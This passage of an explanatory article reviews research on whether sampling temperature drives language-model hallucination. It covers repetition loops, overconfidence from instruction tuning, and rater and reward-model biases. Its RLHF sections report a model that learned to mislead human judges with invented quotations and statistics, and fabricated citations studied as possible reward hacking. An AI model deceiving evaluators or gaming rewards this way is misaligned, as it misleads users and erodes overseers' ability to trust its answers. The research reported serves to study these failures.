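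Some models fabricated slightly less at a setting other than their most accurate one. According to Roig's figures for the shortest documents, moving from the most accurate combination of temperature and hardware to the one with the least fabrication lowered the fabrication rate by a median of 0.2 percentage points. The largest drop was 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B, which still fabricated answers to 49.5 percent of the trap questions.

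In many of the models, temperature changes the fabrication rate so little that the effect is hard to tell from noise. Roig ran Qwen3 235B at T = 0 on two servers with the same type of hardware and measured fabrication rates of 24.0 and 21.6 percent, a larger gap than temperature produced in those models.

The choice of model and the length of the documents mattered much more. With the shortest documents and the best settings for each model, fabrication rates ranged from 1.2 percent for GLM 4.5 to 78.3 percent for Granite 4.0 H Tiny. Skill at finding facts didn't explain the range. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B each found about 90 percent of the facts that were in a single document, but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3.4 percent of the trap questions and Llama to 49.5 percent. Roig suspects that some developers specifically train their models to resist fabrication. GLM 4.6's fabrication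 rate rose from 7.0 percent with the shortest documents to 69.5 percent with the longest.

### Getting stuck at temperature 0

Roig found that temperature had a clearer effect on another failure, repetition. With long documents, some models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, most often at T = 0. The table shows the percentage of responses that reached the limit.

| Model | Document tokens | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
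|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

In eight of the ten models with this problem, the failure rate fell with each increase in temperature from T = 0 to T = 1. With the shortest documents, most models rarely or never got stuck.

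These are the same self-reinforcing loops that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2, and sampling gives the model a chance to leave them at each repetition. Suppose the model gives another repetition a probability of 0.95 and the only alternative 0.05. At T = 0 it never leaves the loop. The chance that it is still stuck after 50 repetitions is about 97 percent at T = 0.4, 48 percent at T = 0.7 and 8 percent at T = 1. The example shows why a little randomness helps less than a lot, although in practice the probability of repeating would change as the loop went on.

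Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 for many uses, as a compromise between maintaining accuracy and avoiding loops. This seems reasonable for long documents, since a response that never ends is useless even if its first lines are faithful. A repetition penalty might also stop the loops at T = 0, but Roig leaves that to future work.

### Other comparisons of low and high temperatures

Trap questions measure whether a model invents an answer when none exists. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers to difficult questions that do have answers. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model being tested has to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming.

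An automated judge then looks up the sources, reading whole documents where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist, if the citation is wrong, or if the source doesn't fully support the claim. Even a true claim fails if the model attaches it to the wrong source. In one example, a model correctly cites the paper introducing SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but describes the set as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers shouldn't change over time. For programming, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

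The researchers tested two models at more than one temperature. The table shows hallucination rates as percentages.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, T = 0 | Claude Opus 4.5, T = 1 | GLM-4.7, T = 0 | GLM-4.7, T = 0.6 | GLM-4.7, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 46.1 | 67.7 | 64.6 | 69.4 |
| Research | 84.0 | 82.2 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 84.7 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 90.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 25.2 | 59.2 | 60.3 | 57.5 |
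| Average | 60.0 | 59.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.5 |

Each average combines the shares of false claims in three subjects with the share of faulty programming responses, so Opus's 60.0 percent isn't the share of its claims that were false. The averages barely changed with temperature, and no subject shows a large, steady rise in errors. The rate that varied most, for GLM-4.7's legal answers, fell and then rose. Each rate is based on up to 1,500 claims or 600 programming responses, so the test could have missed an effect of a few points, but not one as large as the 12-point rise Lee and colleagues measured in their largest base model.

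By comparison, giving Claude Opus 4.5 access to web search cut its average rate from 60.0 to 30.2 percent. Fan and colleagues couldn't vary the temperature of OpenAI's models, which don't offer the setting.

A third comparison tested what models remember without documents. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions about little-known facts on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and others say August 27. A model gets full credit only if it gives both answers. A response fails if it includes neither, or if it gives another answer that is clearly wrong.

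The researchers tested four open-weight models at T = 0 and T = 1, with everything else unchanged:

| Model | Complete answers, T = 0 | Complete answers, T = 1 | Failed answers, T = 0 | Failed answers, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

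The share of complete answers changed by less than half a point in every model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Failures are more relevant to hallucination, although they include "I don't know" responses. They were 0.4 to 1.4 points more common at T = 1 in three of the four models. Pan and colleagues report significance tests only for complete answers, so this increase may be a small real effect or due to chance.

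The remaining study examined errors that start with the user. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave models short clinical cases that each contained one made-up detail and recorded whether the models elaborated on it. According to a summary by the software vendor Respan, they tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 300 cases under three conditions: default settings, a prompt designed to reduce hallucination, and a temperature of 0.

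The share of responses that elaborated on the false detail ranged from 50 to 82 percent across models. Omar and colleagues found that the special prompt lowered the average rate from 66 to 44 percent, and GPT-4o's from 53 to 23 percent. Changing the temperature did not significantly lower the rate. The false statement was already in the prompt, so random sampling didn't have to introduce it. Similarly, the base models elaborated on a Dutch *Modern Family* even under greedy decoding.

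### Why the effect can vanish

A higher temperature does not always cause more errors, because random choices sometimes replace a wrong answer with a right one as well as the reverse, and the two effects can cancel out.

Suppose a model knows two candidate answers to each question. On half the questions it gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, and on the other half it gives the right answer 0.3 and the wrong one 0.7. At T = 1, its expected accuracy is:

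(0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.5

At T = 0, the model always picks the more probable answer. Its chance of being correct rises from 0.7 to 1 on the first half of the questions and falls from 0.3 to 0 on the second half, so its accuracy is again 50 percent. Intermediate temperatures also give 50 percent. At T = 0.5, for example, the two probabilities are about 0.84 and about 0.16, which still average 0.5.

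Temperature does change how consistent the model is. Someone who asks the same question ten times gets the same answer each time at T = 0 and a mixture at T = 1. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, treats a lower temperature as a way to make output more repeatable, but not as a way to prevent hallucinations that come from missing or wrong knowledge.

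The exact balance depends on the more probable answer being right half the time. This table keeps the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3 but varies how often the more probable answer is right.

| Questions where the more probable answer is right | Accuracy at T = 0 | Accuracy at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 54% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 62% |

Greedy decoding improves accuracy when the model's most probable answer is usually right and reduces it when that answer is usually wrong. In the 70 percent row, the model is well calibrated: answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right 70 percent of the time. Random sampling lowers this model's accuracy by 12 points. In the 50 percent row, the model is overconfident, because it still gives its most probable answers 0.7 but only half of them are right. Random sampling doesn't change its accuracy.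 A model can therefore become less sensitive to temperature by becoming overconfident, so lower sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) report results in *Grounded Optimization* that would fit this pattern. They had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 25 artificial résumés to suit job advertisements that invited exaggeration, for example by asking for experience with several cloud computing services when the candidate had used only one. Software counted the unsupported changes, most of which added cloud services the candidate had never mentioned.

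| Temperature | Detected hallucinations per résumé, no safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.24 |

The safeguards included instructions not to invent anything and automatic checks that restored the original text. Without them, a higher temperature made the model leave out some of the invented skills, apparently because the most probable rewrite included them. When the safeguards were in place, the most probable rewrite was usually accurate, and a higher temperature made the model break the rules more often. At T = 1, for instance, the model gave a bank analyst experience of "vector databases" in a job that ended in 2019, before that technology was in common use.

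The numbers are too small to prove this. Without safeguards, the counts varied so much between résumés that the fall from 2.48 to 1.80 could easily be chance. The rise with safeguards amounts to three more errors across all 25 résumés. Indukuri and Agrawal are also cautious about the fall, but they take the rise as a sign that models follow instructions less reliably at higher temperatures.

### Does instruction tuning concentrate the probabilities?

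Another possible explanation, also suggested for repetitive stories, is that instruction tuning may leave so little probability on the alternatives that temperature has little effect. If the 0.7 and 0.3 in the example became 0.97 and 0.03, a model whose most probable answer was right on 60 percent of questions would score 60 percent at T = 0 and 59.4 percent at T = 1. Randomness would then lower the score by less than one point instead of six.

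The most direct evidence comes from *The Alignment Paradox*, in which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, using greedy decoding. They took the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities and counted the answer as highly confident if the mean was at least 0.95. A four-token answer at exactly that level has a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, so a model sampling at T = 1 would still usually give it.

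| Model | Highly confident and right, base | Highly confident and right, tuned | Highly confident and wrong, base | Highly confident and wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.7% | 18.6% | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5% | 23.1% | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 22.4% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 7.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.5% | 30.2% | 0.5% | 9.3% |

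The percentages are shares of all the questions. After instruction tuning, the models gave highly confident answers two to four times as often, and highly confident wrong answers 10 to 35 times as often.

The researchers took the questions that the tuned models had got confidently wrong and sampled ten new answers to each, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The models repeated the same wrong answer in 68.4 percent of cases. Changing the temperature therefore usually has little effect on these errors.

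The chat format explains some of the increase, since the tuned models received their usual chat prompts and the base models didn't. But when Huang and colleagues gave both versions the same plain prompts in a separate test of three model pairs, the tuned versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors, so much of the effect comes from the training itself. They also followed one family of models through its training and found that learning from example answers narrowed the range of likely tokens. Training on people's preferences then widened the gap between the most likely token and the alternatives.

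Even after tuning, between 60 and 76 percent of the models' answers fell below the 0.95 confidence threshold, including at least 83 percent of their wrong answers. Concentration therefore can't be the whole explanation. Temperature could still change many of these answers, so if overall accuracy stays the same, about as many answers must become right as become wrong.

Overconfidence makes that more likely. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.018 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.262 in the tuned version. The base model was therefore close to the well-calibrated case in the example, where randomness does the most damage, and the tuned model was far from it. This could explain why decoding had a large effect in the encyclopedia experiment but has little effect in newer tests.

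This remains an inference, because Huang and colleagues didn't compare accuracy at different temperatures. The models they tested have at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. Their results also cover only short answers. A long answer involves many more choices, and a model that gives one name a high probability may still spread its probability over many possible details to add.

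### Where high temperatures break models

There may still be a limit to how far temperature can be raised. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, tested 12 open-weight models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, with top-p 0.9. The models, which included Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now old. The study measured six abilities, including translation, summarization and following instructions, but not hallucination.

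The ability to follow instructions hardly changed between 0 and 1. Above 1 it fell suddenly, and larger models held out longer:

| Model size | Where instruction following broke down |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 billion parameters | Between T = 1.0 and 1.3 |
| 6 to 13 billion | Between T = 1.3 and 1.6 |
| 40 to 80 billion | Between T = 1.6 and 1.9 |

Summarization followed a similar pattern, except that the largest models showed no clear breakdown below a temperature of 2. Translation suffered most from higher temperatures, presumably because a sentence has only so many correct translations. Creativity scores for the medium and large models were highest at about 1.3, though GPT-3.5 assigned the scores. There is therefore a range in which more randomness might help the largest models write fiction without making them ignore instructions.

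Accuracy falls at high temperatures for the same reason that word choice suffered in the short stories. The many unsuitable tokens together become more likely than the suitable ones. The drop can be sudden. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 100,000 others, the right token's probability falls to about 0.32 at temperature 1.5 and about 0.03 at temperature 2.

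| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right token | 99.999% | 99% | 87% | 71% | 32% |

At temperatures below 1, the right token is nearly certain and changing the temperature makes almost no difference. Above 1, the right token soon loses most of its probability. A top-p cut-off of 0.9 excludes all the wrong tokens at T = 1 but not at T = 1.2, where the right token's probability is below 90 percent. A model that assigns the right token a lower probability to begin with will break down at a lower temperature, which may be why smaller models do.

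*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which used a language model to simulate shoppers choosing between brands of diapers, describes a similar limit. Above a temperature of 1.8, the model's responses became erratic and nonsensical. Such answers are wrong, but they aren't much like hallucinations, because few readers would take them for fact. The common claim about randomness concerns text that is livelier and still believable, so temperatures between 0 and about 1 test it more fairly.

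### Larger differences between models

Fan and colleagues also compared models from the same companies, and those differences were much larger than any effect of temperature in their tests. These are the average hallucination rates without web search:

| Company | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano, 85.1% | GPT-5, 71.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, 79.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 60.0% |
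| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, 69.5% | Gemini 3 Pro, 61.9% |

All of these models date from 2025, and the companies have since released newer ones.

The researchers used a separate set of 350 short questions to see when models decline to answer. Models were more likely to decline when asked about a made-up artwork or research paper than about a real but obscure one. The researchers suspect that training leaves a model with traces of the obscure items, which make a guess more likely. So a model that declines to answer questions about made-up items can still guess about real ones it has only traces of.

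Letting a model reason before it answers reduced hallucinations in some cases. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions fell from 46.4 percent without reasoning to 25.7 percent at the high reasoning setting, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Switching to a different instruction-tuned model, or giving the model a way to look things up, will usually reduce invented facts more than lowering the temperature.

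## Readers' ratings of unsupported detail

Invented detail could make a text more engaging whether or not randomness produced it. One study found that hallucinated replies read slightly more like stories than truthful ones, but it didn't test whether readers enjoyed them more. Studies have also found that people who rate answers often miss false details, especially in assertive answers. Developers train models on such ratings, which can make a model more likely to produce an invented detail than the truth.

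### Do hallucinations read more like stories?

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argued that hallucinations can be valuable. The title is a psychiatric term for filling a gap in memory with a false account, without intending to deceive. People often use stories to make sense of incomplete information, and they proposed that language models' hallucinations resemble these stories.

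To test this, they measured narrativity, which is how much a text resembles a story. They trained a classifier on Reddit texts that experts had labeled as stories or not, and used the probability it assigned to "story" as a text's narrativity score. They then scored replies from three existing collections of conversations with hallucination labels.

| Collection | Source of the hallucinated replies | Hallucinated | Truthful | Effect size |
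|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People, in conversation | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 |
| BEGIN | People and early models such as GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, for the benchmark | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 |

The effect size, calculated here from the paper's figures, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen hallucinated reply would score higher than a randomly chosen truthful one about 65 percent of the time in FaithDial, 64 percent in BEGIN and 53 percent in HaluEval. If the two averages were equal, the figure would be 50 percent.

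We can learn little about current models from the two larger effects, because people wrote all the FaithDial replies and some of those in BEGIN. The FaithDial replies come from the *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversations, and a reply counts as hallucinated if the Wikipedia passage doesn't support it. The remark about a grandfather who heard Elvis Presley sing in Memphis would count, although it may have been true. It is also a small story, and part of the difference probably arises because people tell personal anecdotes like this, which an encyclopedia can't support. The "truthful" group also includes generic and uncooperative replies, which are unlikely to contain a story.

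The difference almost disappears in HaluEval, the only one of the three with hallucinations from an instruction-tuned model. ChatGPT wrote these as plausible false alternatives to correct replies, so they didn't arise naturally either.

Sui and colleagues also state that hallucinated text is more coherent, but the analysis they report relates coherence to narrativity and doesn't compare hallucinated replies with truthful ones. A second model, trained to recognize conversations that had been altered to make less sense, scored coherence from 0 to 1. The predicted score rose from about 0.61 for text with no narrativity to 0.69 for text with the maximum. A gap in narrativity as large as FaithDial's would therefore correspond to a difference in coherence of less than 0.01.

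Narrativity doesn't measure engagement, since even a dull story can score high. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test whether people benefit more from story-like hallucinations than from plain facts. True stories can also score high on narrativity, and a good test would include them, because readers might enjoy the storytelling and gain nothing from the falsehood. The engagement ratings of source-based chatbots don't settle this question either, because the chatbot that invented the most also had a more casual tone.

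### What raters miss

Ratings of answer quality are more common than ratings of enjoyment, because developers use them to compare and train models. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 by how happy they would be to receive them. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. Other workers marked the errors in each text. Factual errors lowered the ratings, but much less than a refusal to answer.

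In a second experiment, the researchers told models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model replied that it didn't know much about the drink and described ordinary gin instead. An assertive one began, "Ah, sloe gin! A classic, delicious, and versatile drink". Workers were told to look for factual errors in the answers and check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found an error.

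| Style of answer | Workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and knew what they were testing, so the true error rates of assertive and cautious answers may differ less than these figures suggest. But workers reported less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in assertive answers and more than half as many in cautious ones, which is hard to explain without some effect of tone. All the answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so the differences in style came from the instructions and not from extra randomness.

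Answers that people judged more assertive also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. A good answer may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers too, until they became repetitive.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalyzed a survey from late 2023 in which 1,396 people stated their priorities and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of factuality at 88.7 on average and creativity at 69.8. But their ratings of the responses were related to length, formatting and the language of refusals at least as closely as to text measures designed to capture the qualities they said they wanted. Those measures are crude, so people may have responded to accuracy in ways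 the measures missed. People who gave a quality high priority did favor models that other participants perceived as strong on it.

Longer answers also tend to contain more information, which makes it hard to tell whether people like the length itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by using a language model to rewrite answers so that one version in each pair had more of one feature but roughly the same substance. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The average correlation between the features and people's choices was −0.12, so people slightly disliked the features on average.

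If padding alone doesn't make an answer more appealing, people who prefer longer answers probably do so because of what the extra text seems to offer, such as explanations, examples and evidence. Invented details can seem to offer the same things when nobody checks them.

### Training a model to win approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If people favor convincing errors, the training can reinforce those errors.

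Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes, too little to read it all carefully. They earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one.

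The researchers trained the model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

| Source of the reward model | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
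| Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but people accepted far more of its wrong answers afterwards. In one example, the model was asked what would happen if funds moved to open-access journals, and it chose the same wrong answer before and after training. Before training, it argued loosely that publishers would have more money to invest. Afterwards, it invented quotations that estimated the benefits to the British and American economies in billions of dollars. One evaluator agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

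The model also fabricated evidence before RLHF, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Wen and colleagues don't report how often it fabricated evidence before and after, so their results show that the fabrications became more convincing, but not whether they became more common. The researchers also trained a version with a reward for correct answers instead of predicted approval. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

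### Reward models that favor invented support

A reward model can have preferences that the people behind its training data don't share. In the matched pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the five features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models also often favored vague answers where people preferred specific ones, so they don't simply reward detail.

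In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases in reward models without deciding in advance which ones to look for. They had a language model suggest possible biases in plain language and refine its suggestions over several rounds. The method recovered known biases and found new ones. One was that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often scored answers with hallucinated content above better ones. The model also gave higher scores to answers with redundant spacing, which few readers would find engaging, so a reward model's preference for invented content isn't proof that people prefer it.

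Citations are a clear case of supporting detail, because an invented one looks as good as a real one until someone checks it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 open-weight models, including base models and versions from later stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8 percent in the base models and 56.7 percent after further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the trained versions but not in the base models. Asking for longer answers didn't have the same effect, so the request for sources itself mattered.

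Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed. It scored the output of the trained versions higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they cited more. An evaluator who counts sources without checking them would therefore reward the fabrication. But Naboulsi didn't vary the reward during training, and the trained versions may just be better at following an instruction to cite something. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven".

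### Why a lower temperature doesn't remove it

Sampling and training can both add invented detail, but they do it differently. Sampling sometimes selects a detail that the model considers less probable than the alternatives. Training changes the probabilities themselves. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the result that RLHF aims at:

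new probability ∝ old probability × exp(R / β)

R is the reward for an answer, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its old probabilities. A smaller β allows the reward to change those probabilities more.

Suppose a model has written "A fire damaged the town library" and can either end the sentence or add an invented detail about the librarian. Before training, it adds the detail with a probability of 0.30. If the reward model scores the detailed version one point higher and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the detail by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.76. The table shows how often the model would add the detail after training at different temperatures.

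| Temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 16% | 30% | 40% |
| After training | 100% | 91% | 76% | 64% |

Greedy decoding leaves the detail out before training and adds it every time after training. At a higher temperature, the trained model sometimes leaves it out. GPT-4.1-nano may have shown this second pattern when it rewrote résumés without safeguards, since it hallucinated less at higher temperatures, but that drop could have been chance. Actual training only approximates the formula, but it can move a model in the same direction.

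Training with a reward model doesn't always lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model from the Skywork V2 family, and the trained model's accuracy on open-ended trivia questions stayed at its original level. Adding a penalty for long answers shortened them but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on those questions. Shortening answers is therefore not a reliable way to make them more truthful. The trivia test scores only the answer, so it could miss invented details in the explanation around it.

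### Errors that raters catch

People reject errors they notice. Before RLHF, the model that Wen and colleagues studied sometimes argued for one answer at first and for the other by the end. Evaluators easily noticed this, and they rejected most of the model's wrong answers even under time pressure. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and their flaws harder to spot. Raters who penalize only the errors they notice discourage clumsy inventions more than believable ones.

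Readers don't always prefer answers with more apparent support. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found that people judging answers to scientific questions preferred fewer but more diverse citations. Some language models judging the same kind of answers had stronger preferences about citations than people did, although the models had no access to the sources.

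Reward models can also penalize false detail when the error is obvious. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives the example of a reward model scoring answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?" "Rome" scored highest. Adding that Rome is also known as the City of Love, a nickname usually given to Paris, lowered the score. Adding the correct nickname, the Eternal City, also lowered it at first, but the score partly recovered once the phrase was complete. This is only one question, and most invented details are harder to recognize.

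Reward models do not always favor length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems. The four newer models chose correctly 75 to 85 percent of the time when the correct solution was the concise one, but only 56 to 71 percent when it was the wordy one. The fifth, an older model, showed the opposite pattern, at 49.5 and 83.7 percent respectively.

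Checking facts during training addresses errors more directly than relying on raters to notice them. In an example from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a language model acting as a judge raised an answer's score by only 0.1 after the researchers corrected a factual error, apparently because it gave more weight to coverage. The researchers instead trained a model with a reward based on checking its answers against retrieved documents. When asked about American states named after royalty, the original model made false statements about Connecticut and Rhode Island. The trained model left them out and added other states that belonged on the list.

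## Bing Chat and museum chatbots

Anyone who releases a chatbot to the public has to decide how lively and how accurate it should be. Microsoft let Bing Chat's users choose a creative style, a precise style or one in between. The National Gallery of Denmark put accuracy first, and its chatbot couldn't answer most of the questions visitors might ask. Neither case isolates the effect of how randomly the model chose its words, so both are better evidence about what people want from a chatbot than about what sampling does.

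### Creative, Balanced and Precise

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 and renamed it Copilot late that year. It combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with Bing's search results. By March 2023, users could choose between three conversation styles. Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* (2023) lists the on-screen description of each style, along with an explanation by Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing. The same site's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023) reports Parakhin's November estimate of how often people used each style.

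| Style | On-screen description | Parakhin's explanation | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | Original and imaginative | For new content; longer, more expressive, slower | About 15% |
| Balanced | Reasonable and coherent | For common tasks such as search; fastest | 60–70% |
| Precise | Factual and concise | Most factual, with the fewest conjectures | About 15% |

Balanced was the default, and many users probably never changed it, so its large share doesn't mean that most people wanted a compromise. Those who switched were about equally likely to choose Creative or Precise.

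None of these descriptions mentions temperature, although the three styles resemble three temperature settings. They mention length and speed, and Search Engine Roundtable also associates Creative with generating images. *Change Conversation Style for Copilot in Windows 11 and Windows 10*, a guide for Windows users, describes answers in the Precise style as shorter and more focused on search. Someone who preferred Creative may therefore have liked the longer answers or the images rather than more random wording.

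The styles disappeared in stages during 2024. In May, a user asked on a Microsoft forum where the two styles other than Balanced had gone (*Why does Copilot's conversation style option leave only "more Balanced"?*, 2024). In July, the user BrittneyRobertson (2024) reported in *Conversation Styles Missing* that all three had vanished for a group testing the business version. Microsoft overhauled Copilot's interface in September, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft updates Copilot with ChatGPT-like interface, mode buttons spotted* (2025). Windows Central's *The new Copilot AI experience* quotes a user of an updated version who complained that they could no longer switch styles.

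A reply to BrittneyRobertson relayed Microsoft support staff's explanation that the company had removed the choice of styles because it wanted to limit "the cognitive overhead of model selection" and have Copilot choose the right model itself. This suggests that the styles could run on different models, but Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) state in *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* that all three used the same model and search results. The forum reply is secondhand and came a year after their tests, so both accounts could be right about different versions. If the models did differ, it would be even harder to attribute any difference between the styles to randomness.

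### Was Precise more accurate?

The best evidence of Bing Chat's errors comes from *Generative AI and elections* (2023), an audit by AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, but it can't show whether more creative answers are less accurate. Between late August and early October, the two organizations used automated browsers to collect 5,759 answers to 867 prompts about the October 2023 elections in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland. Of the 1,374 answers that reviewers checked, 31 percent contained factual errors, 39 percent evaded the question, and 30 percent were fully accurate.

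Some answers gave the wrong election date or listed politicians who had retired. Others contained invented scandals. One falsely accused a Swiss member of parliament of taking money from a lobbying group, financed by drug companies, to campaign for legal cannabis. The answers also varied between attempts. The auditors asked Bing Chat 27 times in German who would become Switzerland's new federal councillor, and got 11 accurate answers, 3 evasions and 13 errors. When they repeated a question about a candidate's controversies, no invented story appeared twice. Random sampling would produce this variation, but the search results behind the answers could also have changed.

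All the automated queries used the default Balanced style, so the audit can't be used to compare its error rate with those of Creative and Precise. After seeing early results, Microsoft recommended Precise for sensitive topics but kept Balanced as the default. In the original tests, Bing Chat recommended four channels on the messaging service Telegram for news about the Swiss elections, three of which were extremist or had extremist leanings. In November, it refused to help with the question, apparently because Microsoft had blocked questions of that kind.

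Liu and colleagues compared Bing Chat's styles on health questions between July and September 2023. They asked each style once, in Japanese, whether each of 30 popular dietary supplements was effective against each of six conditions, including cancer, diabetes and constipation, for a total of 180 questions per style. Two doctors rated the scientific evidence for each combination as showing that the supplement was effective, was ineffective or had an uncertain effect, then rated the chatbot's answers the same way. An answer counted as accurate if its rating matched the rating of the evidence.

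| Answers | Creative | Balanced | Precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement is effective | 29.4% | 47.8% | 45.0% |
| Effect is uncertain | 47.2% | 30.0% | 30.6% |
| Supplement is ineffective | 23.3% | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| Accurate | 36.1% | 31.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. With 180 questions per style, Creative's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 points below Precise's to 14 points above it. So Precise may have been slightly more accurate on these questions, but probably not by much.

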